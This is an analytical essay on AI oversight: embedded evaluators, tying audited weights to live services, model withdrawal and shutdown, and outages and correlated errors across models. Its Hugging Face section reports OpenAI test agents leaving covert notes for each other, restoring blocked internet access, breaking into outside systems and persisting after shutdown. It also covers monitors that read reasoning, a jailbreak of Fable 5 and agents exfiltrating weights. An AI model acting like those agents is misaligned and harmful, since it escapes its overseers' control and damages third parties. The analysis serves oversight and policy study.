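In September 2026, Dario Amodei pledged to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic with access comparable to an employee's, and Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says these "embedded evaluators" should be able to watch models develop during training, talk to staff, and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments.

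By late November, both companies had signed agreements, on very different terms:

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on biological and chemical weapons in a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Four months, with restricted access to staff |
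| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, and no publication about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' inner workings during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

METR has the most access at Anthropic. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may challenge these in public without revealing what Anthropic removed.

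Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to account for its decisions publicly, but some of the evidence could help attackers or competitors, so evaluators examine that evidence and publish their conclusions. The public then has to trust the evaluators instead of the company, so the evaluators' independence is important. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide mentions an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

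OpenAI announced its four evaluators on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It promised them some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and versions of models saved during training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This goes well beyond the research APIs that Bucknall and Trager proposed. People who download an open-weight model usually don't get these materials.

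But the evaluators' access falls short of Altman's pledge. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for such assessments exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

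In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but objects that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. He also notes that OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers closely involved with METR's August inquiry, ostensibly for improperly sharing information during an outside collaboration. Even if the firings were justified, they may make other employees more cautious about talking to evaluators.

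The agreements let evaluators disclose many of the restrictions. Transluce will publish a list of the access it requested and the requests OpenAI refused. Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something Apollo's team learned from an employee, and explain how this limits its conclusions. Readers can then distinguish problems that evaluators looked for and didn't find from those they had no chance to investigate.

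### From the audited weights to the public service

Even a thorough audit helps customers only if they receive the model that the auditors examined. A host could show this in three steps:

1. The host publishes a commitment to the weights.
2. Auditors calculate the fingerprint of the weights in front of them, confirm that it matches, and put it in their report.
3. The host uses a proof or a secure chip to show that the weights behind its public service have the same fingerprint.

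Even if every step works at first, the host can break the connection by changing something after the audit.

Suppose auditors examine version A in January, and the host replaces it with version B in March. The check in step 3 fails if the host still claims to run A, but it succeeds if the host publishes a new fingerprint for B, even though nobody has audited B. Customers' software therefore has to compare the host's published fingerprint with the one in the audit report and warn customers if the two differ.

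Auditors may also be unable to keep up with updates. If an audit takes six weeks, as Transluce's first assessment will, and the host updates its model every four weeks, each report will describe a model that the host has already replaced. The host could keep the audited version available until the next report is ready, which would also give researchers the stable versions that Bucknall and Trager recommended. However, it would then have to delay improvements, including better safeguards, or release them unaudited.

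The host can also change a model's behaviour without changing its weights. Most services put hidden instructions, called a system prompt, before each conversation. If the host changes "refuse all requests for exploits" to "help approved customers write exploits", the fingerprint of the weights stays the same. The audit would still describe the weights accurately, but some customers would be using a service that behaves very differently.

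New tools can make an even bigger difference. A model that can only write text might explain how to attack a network, but the same weights could carry out the attack if given a command line and an internet connection. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, warned that results become less certain as evaluators move from a single model to a system, and then to several agents working together.

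The host could reduce these problems by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint that commits it to a full description of the service, including the weights, system prompt, filters, tools and settings. Auditors could read a secret system prompt and confirm that it is part of that description, while the public would see only the fingerprint.

This would expose changes, but auditors would still have to decide which ones call for new tests. Correcting a spelling mistake in the system prompt shouldn't require another six-week audit, but giving the model a command line probably should. Ten optional tools can be combined in 1,024 ways, and with five system prompts, the same weights can run 5,120 versions of the service. Auditors can't examine every version thoroughly, but they could test the most dangerous combinations, have the host block any they haven't approved, and repeat a short set of automatic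 tests after minor changes.

Customers who use an API can connect the model to software that the host doesn't control, such as a program that sends emails or operates factory machinery. The host can't include these tools in its commitment because it may not know what they do, and their owners can change them at any time. But it can log the instructions the model sends to them and the responses it receives. For these tools, auditors therefore have to rely mainly on the logs.

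## Withdrawing a model and shutting it down

If an audit finds a serious danger, somebody has to be able to act on it. People often demand that a company "shut the model down", but they may mean any of five acts:

1. Blocking a user, so that one person or group can no longer use the model.
2. Removing a capability, so that the model no longer helps with a certain kind of task.
3. Withdrawing a version, so that no customer can use it.
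4. Stopping every running instance, including those the developer uses itself.
5. Ensuring that no copy starts again.

| Act | Hosted model | Copied weights |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking a user | Possible if the host can recognise the person | The publisher can refuse a download, but can't stop anyone who has the file |
| Removing a capability | Possible if a filter or retraining works | The publisher can release a safer version, but users can keep the old one |
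| Withdrawing a version | Possible if every company that hosts it complies | The publisher can only delete its own download page |
| Stopping every running instance | Possible if the developer knows where they all are | Each holder would have to stop their own |
| Ensuring that no copy starts again | Possible if the developer finds every copy and nobody has stolen one | Practically impossible once the file has spread |

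A company can withdraw a model from customers and still use it in its own research. It can also stop every instance and start the model again the next day, because the weights are still on its drives.

Deleting every copy of a model is hard even for its host, because missing one copy is enough to fail. Suppose a company has 50 copies in data centres, backups and researchers' folders, and a 99% chance of finding each one. Its chance of finding them all is 0.99^50, or about 61%. If every copy is encrypted with the same key, the company can destroy the key instead of finding every file, but any copy that somebody saved unencrypted will still work.

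### Stable Diffusion

Bau's example of a release that cannot be recalled is Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose weights Stability AI published. People used the model to make pornographic deepfakes and images of child sexual abuse. So many people had copied it that the company had no practical way to reverse the damage.

Stability AI could train a later version without explicit images and delete the download page, but neither step would change the copies of the model already on other people's computers. A person making illegal images at home could continue without contacting the company. The police could seize that person's computer, but they would need a separate investigation for each offender, and the company can't tell them who got a copy from a friend.

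Stable Diffusion was small enough to run on a home computer, but a recall might partly succeed for a model that needs $200,000 worth of processors. Most people would have to rent the processors, and a government could order the rental companies not to run the model. Anyone who owned enough hardware, or who lived in a country whose government didn't cooperate, could keep running it.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

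Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, to a small number of trusted partners. Three days later, a US government order led the company to withdraw both.

The order was a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. According to Bloomberg's report in News Times (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before it could give any foreign national access to either model. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties if the company disobeyed. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on 12 June and that the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees.

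Lutnick asked Anthropic to block a group of users, but the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everybody. Willison (2026), a programmer, had a script sending Fable 5 a short message about once a minute. The model last answered just before 9:58 p.m., and at 9:59 p.m. the script received an error message recommending the older Claude Opus 4.8. The withdrawal came four hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

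The letter didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces them to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), a legal analysis published during the suspension, describes how the two sides disagreed about the seriousness of the bypass. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix it or take the model down. Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities were minor and that other public models could find them too. It later reported that every model it tested could write the same exploit, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5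 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic's account is more detailed, but the company wanted its product back on sale.

On 26 June, the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports. It lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, and users regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July, about 18 days after losing it.

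Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new filter that, by the company's own measurement, blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic acknowledges that the filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The suspension therefore ended with a capability removed from the service but still present in the model that Fable 5 shares with Mythos 5.

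The suspension worked as a withdrawal. In less than five hours, Anthropic switched off a model that it said was deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and it switched the model back on when the government changed its mind. Being able to undo a withdrawal is valuable when the evidence is in dispute, because a mistaken order then interrupts service for weeks instead of removing the model permanently. A developer that had published the model's weights could not have obeyed the order.

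It is less clear that the suspension made anyone safer. If Anthropic was right, attackers could have got the same help from other models during the suspension. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* argues that an export control works only on something that "lives in one place", and that similar hacking ability was spreading. In one of AISI's simulated attacks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in three. Transformer concedes that this doesn't prove other models had caught up with Mythos, and that export controls can buy time.

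### The July attack on Hugging Face

In the Fable 5 case, everyone knew which model to switch off and who could do it. Neither was clear the following month, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The agents were taking a hacking test that was supposed to keep them off the internet, and they broke into outside systems while looking for ways to pass it. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

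| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note for other agents on an internal OpenAI service |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI opens a security investigation. It later repairs the service and resumes its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents have restored their message board and internet access |
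| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face and spread through its systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to the agents, and it begins stopping the test |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |
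| 23 July | OpenAI has reports that everything using the family of models is shut down, and has locked the weights |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down another saved version that it has since found running |

OpenAI owned or rented the machines that ran the agents, and could have stopped them at any time from May onwards. The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July, but the decisive alert didn't come until 19 July. OpenAI began stopping the test that same day. An earlier alert could have saved more than a week, compared with the hours that a faster shutdown would have saved.

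Hugging Face couldn't ask for a shutdown because it didn't know whose model was attacking. In its disclosure, it considered both a hosted model whose user had bypassed the safeguards and an unrestricted open-weight model. It removed the attackers by closing the vulnerabilities and rebuilding the affected machines. The attack on Hugging Face had been over for days when OpenAI began stopping the test, but the shutdown ended a separate intrusion into OpenAI's own network, which had continued until 19 July.

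OpenAI had already missed a chance to stop the agents. One team noticed the messages in late May, but another handled the outage in July, and the leaders of the July response didn't realise what the message board meant. They repaired the service and restarted the tests. A company can therefore lose the benefit of stopping a model by restarting it before anyone understands what went wrong.

OpenAI has since written clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. For the most severe alerts, staff are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI wants severe cases to eventually trigger a shutdown without a human decision.

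Better monitoring might have prevented the attack. OpenAI already used software that reads its models' written reasoning and flags dangerous plans, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. It made this estimate after the attack, when it knew what to look for, so the software may do worse against an unfamiliar attack.

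The agents also did their damage without being released to the public. Most of the attack came from an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to publish or sell. Identity checks and bans would have made no difference, because the model had no customers. Proofs about OpenAI's public services wouldn't have covered the test either.

OpenAI had given its internal tests weaker protection than its products. When it later repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT, the tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some conditions. A dangerous model that is kept from customers can therefore still harm people who don't use it, as long as it runs on machines that have a route to the internet.

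Stopping every instance is hard even for the company that owns the model, as the last row of the table shows. OpenAI had reports by 23 July that the whole family was shut down, but six days later it found another version still running, with little traffic to draw attention to it. It then moved the saved versions into restricted storage, removed the copies it could find from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys. These steps make an accidental restart less likely, but OpenAI still has the weights and could run the model again.

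### What remains after a model stops

Switching off a model doesn't undo what it has done. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), AI agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one. They downloaded four private code repositories and obtained passwords and other credentials. Inside OpenAI, they could read 956 stored secrets.

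Anyone who had copied those credentials could have used them after the agents stopped, so Hugging Face had to replace the ones it knew about, start replacing others as a precaution and advise users to change their access tokens. OpenAI's technical report describes a similar clean-up at the company, where staff deleted 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and began rebuilding a whole group of servers.

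Shutting down a model can't undo some of its effects. A company can change a stolen password, but it can't make private data secret again once a stranger has a copy. During the attack, agents running GPT-5.6 Sol copied some private test data into a public dataset on Hugging Face. Deleting that dataset would not remove copies people had already downloaded. Abusive images made with Stable Diffusion would also keep circulating even if every copy of the model disappeared.

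A model can also leave programs behind. An agent with access to a rented server could install a small program that sends out stolen files every night. The program wouldn't need the model, so it would keep running until somebody found it.

The worst case would be an agent that copied its own weights to a computer outside the company. The developer would then be unable to stop the model even by switching off every machine the company owned, just as if it had published the weights. OpenAI's responses to the attack included tighter control over access to weights.

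### The cost of stopping

A host that sees a warning has to decide before it knows whether the danger is real. Suppose stopping the service costs C, and failing to stop a real danger costs H. If p is the probability that the danger is real, and stopping in time prevents all the harm, then the host should stop when:

p > C ÷ H

If stopping costs $1 million and the harm would cost $100 million, the host should stop when the probability of harm is above 1%. If hospitals and banks come to rely on the model, so that stopping costs $30 million, the host should wait until the probability is above 30%. The more people depend on a model, the stronger the evidence a host will want before it stops, even if the danger is the same.

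The host will usually set the threshold even higher, because it loses the sales while other people suffer much of the harm. For example, OpenAI says the pauses in its research after July caused it significant costs and delays, but Hugging Face had to rebuild its systems after an attack it had done nothing to cause.

Both kinds of problem appeared within days of the Fable 5 suspension. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter from four members of Congress to Lutnick, pointed out that businesses, public agencies and researchers relied on such models, including to find and fix vulnerabilities. The members asked what evidence the government had used, whether other models had the same abilities, and who could decide to restore access. CEPA, a think tank, argued that an order meant to stop attackers had hurt defenders.

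These objections show how quickly pressure to end a suspension can build, though they don't show that this one was wrong. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, and a model that had been part of hospital software for years would be much harder to withdraw.

Stopping a model is less disruptive when its users have a good substitute. Fable 5's users could switch to Opus 4.8 at once, although it was less capable. The law firm Steptoe advised companies not to let anything critical depend on a single model. Customers who follow that advice protect themselves and make it easier for the host to stop a model when it should.

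### Orders to hosts and orders to publishers

The European Union's AI Act gives regulators a more formal way to intervene than Lutnick's letter. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from companies that provide general-purpose AI models, test the models, require corrective measures and impose fines. OpenMined says these powers cover both hosted and open-weight models, including models that foreign companies offer in the EU. Under Article 93, the Commission can require a company to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. As adopted in 2024, the Act caps fines at 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

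The Act exempts some open models from part of the paperwork. To qualify, a developer has to meet three conditions:

1. The licence lets people use, change and share the model freely.
2. The weights are public, along with information about the model's architecture and use.
3. The developer doesn't make money from the release.

Such a developer doesn't have to prepare technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the model, or appoint an EU representative if it is based outside the EU. It still has to follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Putting the weights online is not enough on its own to qualify for the exemption.

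The exemptions do not apply to a model that poses a "systemic risk", meaning that its abilities could cause serious harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations poses such a risk, although the developer can contest this. The Commission can also classify a model below that threshold as a systemic risk if it is just as capable.

By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each weight and each token of training text. The largest Llama 3.1 has 405 billion weights and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which works out to about 3.6 × 10^25 operations. An open-weight model can therefore easily exceed the threshold, and the most dangerous ones probably will. The exemptions don't protect them from an order to withdraw.

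But the same order achieves much less against a publisher. For AI systems, the Act defines withdrawal as keeping a product from reaching further users, and recall as getting it back from existing users or disabling it. A host can do both by closing the service, because its customers never had the model. A publisher can stop offering the file, which resembles a withdrawal, but it cannot disable the copies people already have. OpenMined concludes that the Act gives regulators more continuing leverage over hosted models, although the legal duties are largely the same.

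An EU order has limits even against a host. A company could comply by blocking customers in Europe and still serve everyone else, including someone who uses the model to attack a European hospital. The order also needs a recipient who can carry it out, and there may be none if many independent hosts each run part of a model.

The Fable 5 order shows that a government may not need a settled legal basis to make a host comply. Lutnick relied on export law, but Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that answering a foreigner's question exports a model, since the user never receives the weights. The Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside export rules. The department could argue that users might rebuild the model by distilling it. The essay answers that the rules on giving software to foreigners inside the United States don't cover compiled programs,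 even though people can sometimes reconstruct the source code from them.

Rozenshtein found the legal authority plausible but thought it far from clear that remote use counts as an export. The House had passed a bill in January to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that its members thought existing law didn't cover it. Anthropic nevertheless obeyed within hours, before any court had considered the question. A host like Anthropic is easy to command, whether or not the order is justified, because it has a known address, staff who could face prosecution and the technical means to comply.

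US export rules also exempt software that is already widely available. According to the Harvard essay, Anthropic could plausibly have claimed this exemption for Fable 5. A company that had put its weights online for everyone would seem to have a stronger claim, so an open release can weaken the legal case for an order as well as the order's practical effect.

Lawfare reports that soon after the suspension began, Z.ai promoted GLM-5.2 as a model that any company could download and run on its own hardware. The Japanese company Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra as "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Customers who fear losing a hosted model have a reason to choose one that nobody can withdraw, so frequent withdrawals could leave fewer people using models that can be withdrawn.

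## Outages and shared errors when many depend on one host

A host that can switch off a model for everyone on purpose can also do so by accident. This makes the host a single point of failure, a part whose breakdown disables everything that depends on it.

Technical faults can harm users in two ways. In a loss of service, the model stops answering, and everyone who relies on it has to wait or find a substitute. In a shared error, the model keeps running but gives everyone the same wrong answer. A clinic whose AI model goes offline notices immediately and can ask a pharmacist instead. If the model wrongly tells the clinic that two drugs are safe together, the mistake may go unnoticed there and at the thousands of other clinics that ask the same question. Companies and governments can also cut users off deliberately, a problem that better engineering alone can't solve.

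### Three outages

On 18 November 2025, ChatGPT went down because of a fault at Cloudflare, a company that delivers web pages and blocks attacks for about 20% of the world's websites. Claude reportedly had problems too (SiliconANGLE, *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline*, 2025). Someone who paid for both services as insurance against an outage could have lost both at once.

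Cloudflare (2025) traces the fault to a routine change in a database's permissions, which led to duplicate entries in a file that Cloudflare uses to recognise bots. The longer file exceeded a limit of 200 entries and crashed the software that read it. Because bots change their tactics quickly, Cloudflare sends a fresh copy of this file to its whole network every few minutes, so the faulty version spread everywhere. Most traffic recovered after about three hours and the last services after nearly six.

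Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud company, had a longer outage on 19 and 20 October 2025 at its data centres in Northern Virginia. ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025) lists Slack, Atlassian and Snapchat among the services affected. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) blames the system that maintains the network addresses of DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services depend. To guard against breakdowns, AWS ran three copies of the program that updates these addresses, each in a separate location. Two of the copies caused the outage between them:

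1. One copy fell behind while applying an old list of addresses.
2. Another copy applied the newest list and began deleting outdated ones.
3. The slow copy overwrote the newest list with its old one.
4. The other copy deleted the old list, which left the database with no addresses at all.

Engineers had to repair the addresses by hand. The database was back in under three hours, but the whole disruption lasted about 14.5 hours, partly because the system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost contact with many of them. It tried to reconnect to so many at once that its attempts timed out.

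AWS's customers could rely only on alternatives they had already set up. Those with copies of their databases in other regions could still use those copies, and servers that were already running stayed up. But customers who had planned to start replacement servers in an emergency couldn't launch them in Northern Virginia. Some also couldn't sign in to AWS's control panel for other regions.

On 23 July 2026, some users of ChatGPT, OpenAI's API and its programming tool Codex had trouble for six hours and 42 minutes. OpenAI (2026) blames an unnamed infrastructure provider. The provider's routine maintenance affected more network equipment than intended and removed the routes that carried traffic in and out of one region. As service recovered, the provider's automatic defences against floods of malicious traffic began blocking legitimate traffic in other regions.

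Two days later, OpenAI itself disrupted the same three products with an incompatible configuration update, according to a separate write-up (OpenAI, 2026). Customers who kept API access as a backup for ChatGPT could have lost both each time. An API backup had worked better in an outage on 10 June 2025, when the API recovered about two and a half hours before ChatGPT, according to the company's status log (OpenAI, 2025).

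### What a second host adds

A host that is available 99.5% of the time is down for about 44 hours a year. That is a realistic figure. OpenAI had two faults in late July and a 40-minute fault on 14 July (OpenAI, 2026). Together they add up to nearly nine hours in a single month, although each affected only some users.

A customer with accounts at two such hosts loses service only when both are down. If their failures are independent, this happens 0.5% × 0.5% of the time, or about 13 minutes a year. But if a tenth of each host's downtime comes from a cause they share, such as a fault at Cloudflare, both are down for the whole of that tenth:

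joint downtime = s × u + ((1 − s) × u)^n

Here u is the fraction of time each host is down, s is the share of downtime with a common cause, and n is the number of hosts. With two hosts, both are down at once for about 4.4 hours a year from a common cause and another 11 minutes by coincidence.

| Hosts | Yearly downtime if failures are independent | Yearly downtime if a tenth has a common cause |
|---|---|---|
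| 1 | 44 hours | 44 hours |
| 2 | 13 minutes | 4.6 hours |
| 3 | 4 seconds | 4.4 hours |

Adding a third host removes the 11 minutes of coincidental downtime, but no number of extra hosts with the same weakness would reduce the 4.4 hours of shared downtime. Halving that shared downtime would save more than two hours. Customers should therefore find out which suppliers their hosts have in common before adding another.

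Two AI companies may rent machines from the same cloud, use the same network service, or buy the same make of chip, whose software could fail everywhere at once. Machines that run identical software share a cause of failure even when they are far apart, as AWS found with its address-updating programs. Splitting one model among many hosts leaves it exposed to the same shared causes, and hosts that drop out must also be replaced.

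The surviving host also needs enough spare capacity for everyone who switches. Suppose two hosts each handle a million requests an hour and have capacity for 200,000 more. If one fails, the other can take on only 200,000 of the failed host's requests, and the remaining 800,000 go unanswered. A customer who tests the backup on an ordinary day won't discover this, because nobody else is switching then.

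### The same mistake everywhere

Most backup systems start when a service stops responding, so they don't protect against a service that responds wrongly. During the AWS outage, the company's support site moved to another region as planned. AWS had designed the site to bypass one of its components if it failed to respond, but the component sent back invalid data instead, and the site locked out legitimate customers.

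Researchers call the use of one algorithm by many decision-makers "algorithmic monoculture", after fields planted with a single crop that one disease can destroy. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, prove that sharing an algorithm can lead to worse decisions even when the algorithm is more accurate and conditions are normal. The crop comparison misses this harm because it suggests that such an algorithm becomes dangerous only when conditions change.

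In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked person still available. Each firm can use its own recruiters' ranking or a more accurate ranking from a vendor, which gives both firms the same one.

A more accurate ranking can do harm when firms share it, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose one of many candidates is outstanding, and each firm's recruiters independently rank that person first half of the time. The firm that chooses first has a 50% chance of hiring them, and if it fails, the second firm has a 50% chance, so the chance that either hires them is 75%. A vendor's algorithm ranks the person first 65% of the time and second 5% of the time. If both firms use it, the chance that either hires the person is only 70%, because when the first firm misses them, the second firm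 usually does too.

Neither firm would gain by going back to its own recruiters. With the shared algorithm, each firm hires the outstanding candidate 35% of the time. A firm that went back while its competitor kept the algorithm would hire that candidate about 34% of the time.

This paradox depends on competition, since two firms can't hire the same person. Two programmers who ask the same model to fix a bug can both use the answer, so a more accurate model helps both of them. But they lose an independent second opinion, as does everyone who shares a model.

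Raghavan has since argued that critics exaggerate the danger. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that when the number of jobs is fixed, a shared algorithm leaves no more people unemployed than a variety of algorithms would. A shared algorithm may also make discrimination easier to detect and remove, because there is only one ranking to examine. They add that a single service could combine several algorithms and do at least as well as using them separately, though they are unsure whether this is feasible. A host could try this with several AI models, but the benefit would depend on the models making different mistakes.

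### How often different models fail together

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random guessing among the three wrong options would have produced 33%. More accurate models were more likely to give the same wrong answer, even when they came from different companies.

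Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two answers was better. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, on a scale where 0 means that mistakes are unrelated and 1 means that they always coincide. Hossain and colleagues convert this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

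equivalent judges = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With a correlation ρ of 0.56, n = 3 judges are equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Even an unlimited number of judges with the same correlation would be equivalent to fewer than two.

A vote among models can therefore be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but the models that were wrong mostly chose the same wrong option, so they could outvote the models that were right.

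Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and every model failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%). A user who switched providers would still have got wrong answers to those problems. However, 17 is a small number, and any error in the answer key would also make every model appear to fail.

How much models share errors depends on the models and the task. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.12 between Claude and Gemini over 62 tasks, while most of the other models had correlations of about 0.90 with one another.

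The measured agreement between models also depends on how researchers account for question difficulty. Two students who both miss the hardest exam question haven't necessarily copied from each other. When Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) adjusted for difficulty in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, much of the excess agreement in earlier data disappeared, and some correlations became slightly negative. But researchers estimate difficulty from the models' own results. If every model has the same weakness, the questions that expose it will look difficult, and the adjustment will hide it.

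A second model doesn't help someone who needs a correct answer, whether the models fail because they share a blind spot or because the question is hard. The remedy depends on the cause, because training models on more varied data might remove a shared blind spot but wouldn't make a hard question easier.

### Copies share flaws, and repairs

Replacing one host with thousands of private copies of its model protects against that host's outages but doesn't produce different answers. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies of the same open-weight model were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters and were collectively no more accurate than one copy. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured an error correlation of 0.91 between repeated answers from the same model and 0.59 between answers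 from different models. A hospital that wants a second opinion should therefore use a different model, even if it has to access both models through hosts.

A host can repair a flaw for all its users, while people with their own copies must install the repair themselves. But a faulty update from a host also reaches everyone at once, as happened to Cloudflare's customers. Hosts can reduce this risk by sending each change to a small share of users first and watching for errors. The remaining users then wait longer for repairs, so an urgent correction calls for a shorter trial than a new feature. People with their own copies can wait to install an update until others have tried it.

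### Switching providers and keeping a local fallback

OpenMined cites a 2025 survey of 100 chief information officers in which 37% said their companies used five or more models. A program called a router can send requests to a second provider when the first doesn't respond, but the router needs its own backup, or it becomes a new single point of failure.

Routers are less useful against wrong answers than against outages, because a program can easily detect that a model hasn't responded but usually can't tell in advance which model will be right. Chen tested routers on a pool of 15 models. In one test, GPT-5-mini read a description of each model's strengths and chose which one should answer. It sent every question to the model with the best overall record, so the customer would have done just as well using that model without a router.

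Running an open-weight model on the customer's own hardware avoids the hosts' networks. This also worked for Hugging Face when hosted models refused to read its attack logs. Open-weight models will usually be weaker than the best hosted models, and the largest ones need expensive hardware that may sit idle most of the year. A clinic could instead keep a small model for urgent tasks, such as summarising patient notes, and leave other tasks until the outage ends.

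A local model may also provide a more independent second opinion. Hossain and colleagues found an error correlation of 0.07 between leading closed models and small open-weight ones, compared with 0.42 between leading models from different companies. Adding five small models to a panel of six leading ones made it equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. But the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time, and the mixed panel's vote was less accurate than that of GPT, Claude and Grok alone. Small models are therefore more useful for flagging answers that a person should check than for outvoting larger models.

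### Rules for critical suppliers

Individual customers can't easily see which suppliers their hosts have in common, and financial regulators have begun to identify them. In July 2026, the British government designated AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle as the first "critical third parties", suppliers whose failure could threaten the country's financial stability (National Law Review, *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System*, 2026). Five more designations in November brought the total to nine (Wraight, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, 2026). The European Union has designated 19 suppliers under a similar law.

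British regulators can now demand information from these companies, assess how well they would withstand a failure, and set and enforce rules for them. The Bank of England's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties* (2026) says the companies must manage risks to their critical services and keep regulators and customers informed during major incidents. The rules cover only services to the financial sector, so they don't directly protect a hospital that uses the same cloud.

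According to Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime* (2026), Parliament's Treasury Committee said that the government may need to designate specific AI firms under these rules as banks use AI more. The rules deal mainly with loss of service. A regulator worried about shared errors would also have to test whether different banks' models make the same mistakes, for example about which borrowers are likely to default.

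Banks remain responsible for their own contingency plans. A bank could test its plan by cutting off its main AI model for an hour on a quiet day, but it would learn little about a wider outage if the backup ran on the same cloud.

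## The power that hosting gives to companies and governments

The controls that let a host stop a criminal also work on everyone else. A host can refuse a request, read it, charge more for it, or close the account of a customer who has done nothing wrong. Anyone who buys the host, or can give it orders, gains the same controls. A second provider protects a customer from technical faults, but helps less when both providers obey the same government or have the same reason to refuse.

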